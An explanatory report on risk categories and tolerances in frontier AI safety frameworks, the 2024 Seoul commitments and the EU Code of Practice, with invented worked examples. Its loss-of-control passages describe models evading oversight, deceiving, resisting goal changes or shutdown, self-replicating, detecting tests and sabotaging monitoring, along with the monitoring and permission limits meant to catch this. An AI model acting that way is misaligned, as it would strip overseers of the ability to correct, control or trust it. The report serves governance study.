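# Risk categories and risk tolerances in frontier AI safety frameworks

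## What a risk tolerance is and which harms it covers

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe harms its models might cause, how it tests for them, and what it will do if the results are bad. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are the most capable of their time or close to it. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frameworks in late 2023. Twelve developers had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks. Lawmakers and regulators in places including California and the EU now require or expect something similar.

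A framework has to specify which harms it covers, because a general-purpose model can contribute to almost any kind of harm and nobody can test for all of them. It also has to set limits on how much of each risk to accept. Without those limits, a developer would have to study the risk of biological attack, for example, but could release the model whatever it found.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which looks at how other industries cap risk, points out that a narrower category of harm calls for a stricter limit because it makes up a smaller share of the total risk. The US aerospace industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the permitted total about the same. By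 the same arithmetic, a developer that splits one category into three and keeps the old limit for each roughly triples the risk it accepts.

### Tolerances, thresholds and margins

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A *risk tolerance* is the amount of a given risk that a developer or regulator is prepared to accept. Since no release is free of risk, every developer that releases a model has a risk tolerance, even if nobody at the company has stated it.

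A *risk threshold* is a limit stated in terms of likelihood and severity. For example, in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry considers the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

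A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model can do, which developers use as a stand-in for a risk threshold. An example is "The model can guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon." The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert workshop, warns that these terms have no universally accepted definitions, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability limits "risk thresholds".

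*Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline, such as a search engine or the tools available in a particular year. Evaluators can measure it by giving the same exercise to two groups, only one of which can use the model. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to the risk that other available models and tools already pose. Koessler and colleagues advise stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

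*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests or rules about who gets access. Developers consider it after testing a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this process in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In its account, crossing a capability threshold does not by itself rule out a release, but the developer has to consider stronger safeguards and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

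A *safety margin* is the gap left between a measured capability and the limit to allow for error and for progress between tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires the margin to account for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that users get around the safeguards.

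### Why developers mostly limit capability

A limit on risk seems the most direct way to keep risk down, but it is hard to apply because someone has to estimate the probability of a rare event that has never happened. Nuclear engineers can start from records of how often components fail, but AI analysts have few past incidents to go on, so they have to rely on risk models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to carry out an attack and with what means.

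Small errors in estimating risk also compound. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances of the steps. In an example with figures invented here, an analyst gives each of an attack's five steps a 50% chance of success, which gives the whole attack about a 3% chance. If the true chance for each step is 60%, the whole attack has an almost 8% chance, about two and a half times the analyst's estimate. The paper gives only illustrative estimates for cyber, and these rest on a figure for worldwide cybercrime damage that might be anywhere between 100 billion and 1 trillion dollars a year. For biological weapons, it concludes that the evidence is too thin to support a number.

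Capability is easier to measure than risk because an evaluator can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds, and a government laboratory can repeat the test. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it surveyed.

Some participants at the workshop the OECD describes argued that this difficulty is not decisive, because nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair reason to start estimating now, but it gives little reason to trust the first estimates. A developer that wants to release a model also has an incentive to arrive at a low estimate, and greater uncertainty gives it more room to do so.

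A capability threshold still depends on a judgement about probability, but leaves it unstated. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access, and how well prepared their targets are, so a cyber threshold and a biology threshold that look equally strict may allow very different amounts of risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding about a model. In 2024 they could find no company with a clear risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for one in OpenAI's framework and found no probability attached to any specific risk.

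### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A certain kind of attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Two developers, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that crosses the same capability threshold. Analysts estimate that unrestricted access to either model would make the attack five times as likely. Each company has safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk.

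| Quantity | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | given | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk with the model, no safeguards | 1 × 5 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Marginal risk, no safeguards | 5 − 1 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Marginal risk left after safeguards | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 in 10,000 |

Alder tolerates an added risk of 0.1 in 10,000, so it has to hold its model back until its safeguards stop 97.5% of the added risk. Birch tolerates 1 in 10,000, so it releases its model. The companies have the same capability threshold, test result and safeguards, but they reach opposite decisions because they have different risk tolerances, which they may never have published.

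Birch's decision could also be wrong, because its safeguards may be less effective than it estimated. If they stop only 70% of the added risk, the residual risk is 1.2 in 10,000, which is over the limit, and Birch should have kept the model in the laboratory. A safety margin guards against this kind of error. If Birch had required its estimate to be no more than a third of the limit, the estimate of 0.4 in 10,000 would have failed.

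The choice of baseline can matter as much as the tolerance. Suppose a third company releases an equivalent model with no safeguards, which raises the yearly chance to 5 in 10,000. Alder's model adds almost nothing to that new baseline, so Alder can release it without changing its strict tolerance. Or suppose five companies each release a model that adds 0.4 in 10,000, and the additions sum. Each model passes Birch's test, but together they add 2 in 10,000, twice what Birch would accept from one model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Freezing the baseline at some past year avoids it, but holds back careful developers while careless ones go ahead.

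A fuller calculation would also include severity. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does. They do this with and without AI, then take the difference. The hypothetical factor of five could come from more attempts, a higher chance of success or both, and these call for different safeguards. How a company releases its model also matters, because users who can download a model can remove the protections that the 90% figure depends on.

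We can't tell from this whether Alder or Birch has the right tolerance. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, and the numerical proposals published so far have not produced one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that even under the EU Code, providers choose the level themselves. However, they may not adjust it once a release decision is near.

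### The five categories

Frameworks leave out most of what could go wrong with AI, including most effects on jobs. The Frontier Model Forum reserves them for risks that a new model makes materially worse, that could plausibly lead to severe, large-scale harm, and whose harm could happen too fast to correct or be impossible to undo.

Five categories recur among the remaining harms, and they differ in their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. A developer can deal with a malicious user by refusing requests or closing an account, but neither helps much if the danger comes from the model itself.

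Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons threaten the general public, potentially in very large numbers. The concern is human misuse, in which AI helps a person or group that wants to attack but lacks some of the necessary skill. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes two versions of this risk, in which AI either enables non-experts to make existing weapons or helps experts create more novel agents. Biology gets the most attention. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international expert consensus that improving models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

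Offensive cyber means using a model to carry out or greatly assist attacks on computer systems. These attacks may harm the firms and individuals who own the systems, or everyone who depends on a power grid or payment network that stops working. A model can help by finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, or running much of an attack with little supervision. Frameworks generally treat this as human misuse too. Unlike AI-assisted biological attacks, cybercrime is already common and costly, so the debate is over how much a model adds to it.

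Harmful manipulation is the regulatory name for a category that companies have often called persuasion. It covers distorting people's beliefs or behaviour at scale or in high-stakes decisions. Those harmed include the people deceived and, when the target is an election or a senior official, everyone affected by the result. In the usual scenario, a human campaigner uses a model to produce persuasive or deceptive messages tailored to each recipient. It is hard to write a limit for this harm because it is difficult to measure in deaths or dollars. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's table, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list the category by name.

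Loss of control covers situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This might happen because training gave the model aims that its developers did not intend, and it resists correction or evades oversight. The danger comes from the model itself, so harm does not require a malicious user, and it could fall on anyone affected by the systems the model can act on. Risk estimates are weakest for this category because there is no historical record of large-scale harm to provide a baseline.

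Autonomy is a model's capacity to carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human direction. It is useful and does no harm by itself. The main worry is that models that automate AI research could speed up progress until developers and governments no longer have time to respond to the other dangers. Automated research might serve a malicious user or a model that has escaped control, so Anterola and colleagues do not tie it to a single path to harm and instead look for jumps in the rate of AI progress. Frameworks differ on where to put autonomy. OpenAI's first framework made model autonomy its own category, and Microsoft's has one for advanced autonomy. The EU Code has no such category, but it lists the capability to operate autonomously as a source of risk and includes a model that creates or improves AI systems on its own as one way people might lose control.

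## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under the commitments, every signatory must decide how much risk it will accept, but it can choose which risks to cover and where to set the limit.

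### What the companies agreed to

The text has eight numbered paragraphs, of which II and IV deal with risk tolerance. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under paragraph II, a company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, check whether a model has crossed them, and monitor how close it is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. Trusted outsiders should have a say in the thresholds, including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. That phrase appears four times in the commitments, and in practice the company decides what is appropriate.

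Under Paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a risk threshold may continue developing and deploying it only if the company judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The promise therefore covers training as well as release, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors continue.

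The other commitments concern process. Companies promise to assess risk before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Finally, they agree to assign staff and resources to this work and to report on it publicly, though they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

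A footnote lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Capability thresholds fit awkwardly with paragraph IV, however. Filters lower the residual risk without making the underlying model less capable, so a company can't compare its residual risk with a capability threshold. It has to judge separately how much protection is enough, and the commitments contain no guidance on that.

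Alder and Birch, the invented companies with different tolerances, could both sign the commitments and comply by publishing only the capability threshold they share.

### Why the choice of risks stayed open

The commitments do not require a framework to cover any of the five categories of harm, and they do not define "severe risks". They mention cybersecurity only as a way for companies to protect their own models, and societal risks only as a subject for research.

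The signatories disagreed on what mattered most. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Cohere's chief executive Aidan Gomez named misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop as the most pressing concerns. In the same release, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, spoke of red lines beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous to public safety. The frameworks that followed differ in the same way. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while the framework from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, covers biological threats and offensive cyber. METR lists both as frontier safety policies.

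There is reason to allow this freedom, since the companies cited the evolving state of the science, and a list fixed in 2024 might have left out a danger that became obvious a year later. But it also lets a company leave out the risk its models are most likely to pose. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who otherwise welcomed the commitments, argued in the press release that thresholds need to be interoperable between companies and countries, which is hard to achieve if the companies aren't measuring the same harms. A short compulsory list with room for additions would have met both concerns, and it was probably achievable, because ministers at the same summit named two severe risks the next day.

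### The ministerial statement

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May. China was not one of those countries, although the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Ministers recognised that a severe risk could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. The wording leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and help to a government's own weapons programme. It also gives no baseline for measuring uplift, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a model that slightly outperforms a search engine would "meaningfully assist" someone.

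The other severe risk is that a model evades human oversight. Ministers gave three ways this might happen: getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human approval. Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running there. The wording covers a model's propensity to evade oversight as well as its capability. A test of capability alone would not measure propensity, since a model may be able to deceive its developers but almost never do so.

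The paragraph mentions manipulation only as a way for a model to escape control, so it doesn't cover a campaign to sway an election with AI-written messages. It also omits offensive cyber capabilities, which nearly every company framework now includes, and the automation of AI research.

Ministers set no tolerance for either risk. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) presented this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. That description is generous, since the plan was only to have proposals ready for discussion.

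The ministers' list doesn't bind the companies either. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the Seoul Declaration, in which the leaders of ten countries and the EU "note" the company commitments but "welcome" a separate statement on scientific cooperation. In diplomatic language, noting something means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

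Paragraph II asks companies to align their thresholds with international agreements that their home governments have joined. Many governments belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, both of which the ministers cited, so the paragraph arguably brings chemical and biological weapons into the frameworks indirectly. But the treaties ban the weapons themselves, and a company can't use them to determine how much help from a chatbot is too much.

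### Who signed and who has published

Four more companies have joined the original sixteen. The table combines the list of original signatories with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, as it stood in December 2025.

| Status in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
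| Related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | none |
| No framework published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. Ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had therefore published such a framework, which was the most basic thing they had promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework.

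Some of the companies that did publish fell short in other ways. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, reported just after the French summit that most of the sixteen had missed at least one component of the pledge. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, and xAI's document was still a draft. A company could fail this test over a minor omission, so the count of missing frameworks is better evidence of non-compliance.

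The frameworks also have gaps on central points. Paragraph IV calls for companies to halt both deployment and development when they cannot keep risk below their thresholds. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, while Cohere's sets neither. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against its own criteria and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median score. It also found the commitments in many frameworks too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. This is a serious problem because the scheme has no inspector and relies mainly on public scrutiny.

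### What has changed since Seoul

The text of the commitments has not changed since 2024. As of June 2026, the update log on the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed only one change, the addition of new signatories on 7 February 2025. The summits in France and India produced no revisions.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and its reviewers grade strictly, but the policies are public, so anyone can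 compare the old wording with the new.

It is less clear whether these changes break the Seoul commitments. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. Paragraph IV, however, commits them to a result. If a company kept developing a model above its own threshold because a rival was ahead, that would be hard to reconcile with the commitment, whatever reasons the company gave.

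A company could avoid the conflict by raising the threshold. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, which suggests that a company shouldn't move one after a model has reached it, but nobody is responsible for enforcing this.

### Did the commitments produce the frameworks?

The idea of safety frameworks predates the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, described companies setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific mitigations at each one. In the press release for the Seoul commitments, companies were asked to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju compared the new promises with the framework her company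 had adopted the year before. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), companies introduced the frameworks, and governments and industry then recognised their importance at Seoul.

That explains why the first three companies published policies, but not why the other nine did. Only three frontier safety policies were available when METR first compared them in August 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have independently decided to do this in the same month. xAI released a draft, which also suggests that it was trying to meet the deadline.

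Comparing signatories with non-signatories is a weaker test of whether the commitments led companies to publish frameworks. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers. Five of the seven signatories among them had published a framework, while the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not. But both non-signatories are Chinese, and the Chinese signatories had not published frameworks either, so differences between countries could explain the result just as well. Companies that were already willing to write a framework may also have been more willing to sign.

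The EU was also drafting its Code of Practice when the deadline arrived, which gave companies selling in Europe a separate reason to prepare. Even so, the clustering of frameworks in February 2025 is hard to explain without the Seoul commitments. The commitments probably turned a practice of three companies into an industry norm but had much less effect on what the frameworks contained, because a company could satisfy most of the text with whatever risks and limits it already preferred.

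Doubts about voluntary promises were already common at the time. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, but three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The EU and several US states have since passed laws that call for safety frameworks, so it is no longer possible to tell how many companies would keep one because of the Seoul commitments alone.

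## The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that AI companies can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. The Seoul commitments let companies choose which severe risks to cover, but the Code specifies four: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies still choose how much of each risk to accept, but they have to justify that choice to a regulator, which has been able to fine them since August 2026.

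### The law behind the Code

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

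Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

The Act contains little detail on how to do any of this, and the Code fills that gap. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen. The Code's two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models more widely.

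A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and satisfy the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Signing is easier, but it doesn't earn a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume the company complies. *Article 55* of the Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised European standards, and the Code is a stopgap until those standards arrive. According to the Code's opening page, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET nonetheless describes the benefit of signing as a presumption of conformity.

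### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. According to Dataconomy, Meta publicly refused to sign in protest at the legislation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

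The safety chapter affects only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Many of the 21 signatories are smaller firms that may never build such a model.

Mistral signed the Code but had not published a safety framework by June 2026. This isn't necessarily a breach. Signatories with a systemic-risk model must give their full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but they have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Much of the scrutiny under the Code therefore happens in private, whereas the Seoul commitments relied on the public to notice a weak framework.

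### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter defines four "specified systemic risks". A signatory has to analyse all four for every model with systemic risk, even if it thinks one is unlikely.

The CBRN category covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. It includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it, so it covers help to experts as well as to beginners. Unlike the Seoul ministers, the Code does not limit the category to chemical and biological weapons or to non-state actors. Because the category includes accidents, it also seems to cover a laboratory worker who means no harm but follows dangerous advice.

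For loss of control, the appendix lists ways in which people might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model:

- misalignment with human intent or values
- self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it
- self-replication and self-improvement
- deception, resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking
- creating or improving AI systems autonomously

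Some of these are capabilities and others are propensities, so a provider can't dismiss the risk just because its model has never tried to escape. The definition has no minimum scale, so a model that ignored a shutdown command in a harmless test might seem to meet it. But in cases of doubt, signatories have to read the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a small malfunction would probably not qualify.

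Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, a model can contribute by making attacks easier or more damaging. Examples include discovering vulnerabilities automatically and scaling up attacks. Millions of crude phishing emails are harder to classify because they are large-scale but not sophisticated.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It puts particular weight on long conversations and on influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect. A campaign that used a model to talk thousands of voters out of voting would count, and so would an effort to deceive one central banker. A chatbot that worsened a single lonely user's delusions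 probably would not. If it did the same to a million users, it would affect a large population, but it is unclear whether anyone would have distorted their beliefs "strategically".

Three of the definitions depend on the word "significantly" but give no baseline, and the Seoul ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist" also lacks one.

### Other risks a provider has to look for

Beyond the four specified risks, each signatory must also search for other systemic risks, starting from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition. The examples it must consider include major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, animal welfare (which the Code calls "non-human welfare"), economic security, concentration of power, and sexual images of children.

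The provider then narrows the list, keeping only risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The case for keeping a risk is stronger if the harm happens too quickly for safeguards to keep up, is hard to reverse, or could be caused on a large scale by a few people. The provider must also consider possible sources of the risk, such as a model's tendency to discriminate and the number of people who use it.

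Providers could exclude many familiar harms at this stage. Biased hiring advice, for example, can be widespread and serious, but older and weaker models can give it too, so a provider could argue that it isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The provider must describe its search for risks in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office when it releases a model. The AI Office can therefore see whether the provider searched properly, but the Code doesn't guarantee that any fifth risk will remain at the end of the process.

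The European Commission may want providers to address more than the four specified risks. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside those risks as an example of what providers have to address.

### How a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable

For each risk, a provider develops scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests its model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number, a rating such as "moderate", or a combination such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

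The provider then defines risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. The definitions may also include other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the provider still has a tier to apply as its models become more dangerous. For a risk outside the specified four, the provider can use another test of acceptability if tiers aren't suitable.

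The company's framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also forecast when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on surveys or on estimates they make together. The company and the AI Office can use the forecast to see in advance when the next set of safeguards has to be ready.

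The provider must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and all systemic risks combined, are acceptable, and why that method is sound. The combined judgement is difficult because there is no obvious way to add capability tiers together, such as a biology tier and a cyber tier. The US aerospace industry could replace three separate limits with a single total because all three were probabilities.

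The provider must also apply a safety margin. The Code lists the kinds of error this margin must allow for but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

For example, a hypothetical provider called Cedar might measure offensive cyber capability by the longest task its model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Tier 1 starts at one hour, Tier 2 at eight hours and Tier 3 at forty. Cedar's new model manages tasks of up to six hours, which is below Tier 2. But the tests may have missed something, so Cedar treats a tier as reached when a model gets to half its threshold. For Tier 2 that is four hours, so the model needs the Tier 2 safeguards, which are identity checks and monitoring for misuse. The model hasn't reached Tier 3, so Cedar doesn't have to add a Tier 4 yet.

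Suppose outside testers then find an easy way around the monitoring, and Cedar concludes that the risk is unacceptable. Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Cedar therefore has to withhold the model from the market, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, improve its safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. The same rule applies if Cedar can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

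When Cedar releases the model, its Model Report must include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Cedar generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

Providers must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. Before then, they have to run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training, and investigate further if the results warrant it. This may be a weakness in how the Code handles risks from loss of control and automated AI research, since a company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it.

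None of these steps sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. Alder and Birch could both sign the Code and comply with it despite their different tolerances. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code would require each company to send the AI Office its reasons for its tolerance, and the AI Office could compare them.

### What a set of tiers can look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that need a framework under the Code, written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer. METR cautions that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's tiers, that the safeguards might not be sufficient, and that the template might not fully adhere to the Code. The template still illustrates how much a company has to decide for itself.

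| Risk | Example tier from METR's template | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities |
| CBRN | Gives non-experts expert-level guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people | Thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards without finding a universal method |
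| Loss of control: AI research | Completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or more than doubles researchers' speed | A safety case that a third party approves before the company uses the model internally |
| Loss of control: sabotage | Could undermine the developer's own security, safety research or monitoring | Limited permissions and automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning |

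The cyber tier is the easiest to check because an evaluator can count how many challenges the model solves. How well that score predicts actual harm is less certain. METR is concerned about models that can carry out damaging attacks for no more than the cost of hiring experts, and eight-hour challenges are a proxy for this ability.

For CBRN, the template relies on precedent. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached a similar threshold. METR therefore presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of uplift, shows otherwise. This is practical, but it makes a few companies' cautious guesses about their own models the standard for everyone else.

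The tier also leaves out two of the four kinds of weapon that the Code specifies. METR excludes radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to get. These judgements are reasonable, but a real company would need to justify them to the AI Office.

METR splits loss of control in two because a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous even if it does exactly what its developers want, while a model capable of sabotage is dangerous if it doesn't share their aims. METR gives no number for the sabotage tier and suggests only that this kind of sabotage probably requires high reliability on long projects, so it is hard to see how the tier meets the requirement to be measurable.

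The part on harmful manipulation begins with a note that a company should define a measurable risk tier. This is harder for manipulation than for hacking because, unlike a hacking challenge, a persuasion test has no single right answer, and its result depends on who is being persuaded and of what.

METR's numbers date from August 2025. A developer whose model has passed one of these tiers needs to add a higher one. For biology, METR suggests a tier for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

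### When a competitor is less careful

The Code contains no exception for a company whose rivals take more risk. Some companies have written such an exception into their own frameworks, and the signatories have discussed whether that is acceptable. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce considered "marginal-risk clauses", which let a company change its safety approach because competitors are releasing increasingly capable and potentially unsafe models. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office stressed that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The taskforce also discussed how information about real-world use could supplement companies' pre-release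 tests.

A signatory may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, yet the AI Office's position leaves room for these clauses, probably because the company defines "acceptable". If its criteria refer to marginal risk, a reckless competitor can make the company's model acceptable by raising the baseline, as the third company did for Alder. Considering marginal risk makes some sense, because holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the limit for all of them.

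The Code applies a version of this reasoning to security. A model is exempt from the requirements on theft and unauthorised access if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. That makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The reasoning is weaker for release, because a second dangerous model can reach more users, be easier to use, or fail in different ways.

### Should companies set their own limits?

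Under the Code, the company that wants to release a model also defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. Regulators in other industries don't usually let the operator set the limit on risk. The operator of a British nuclear plant, for example, can't decide for itself that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a member of the public is tolerable.

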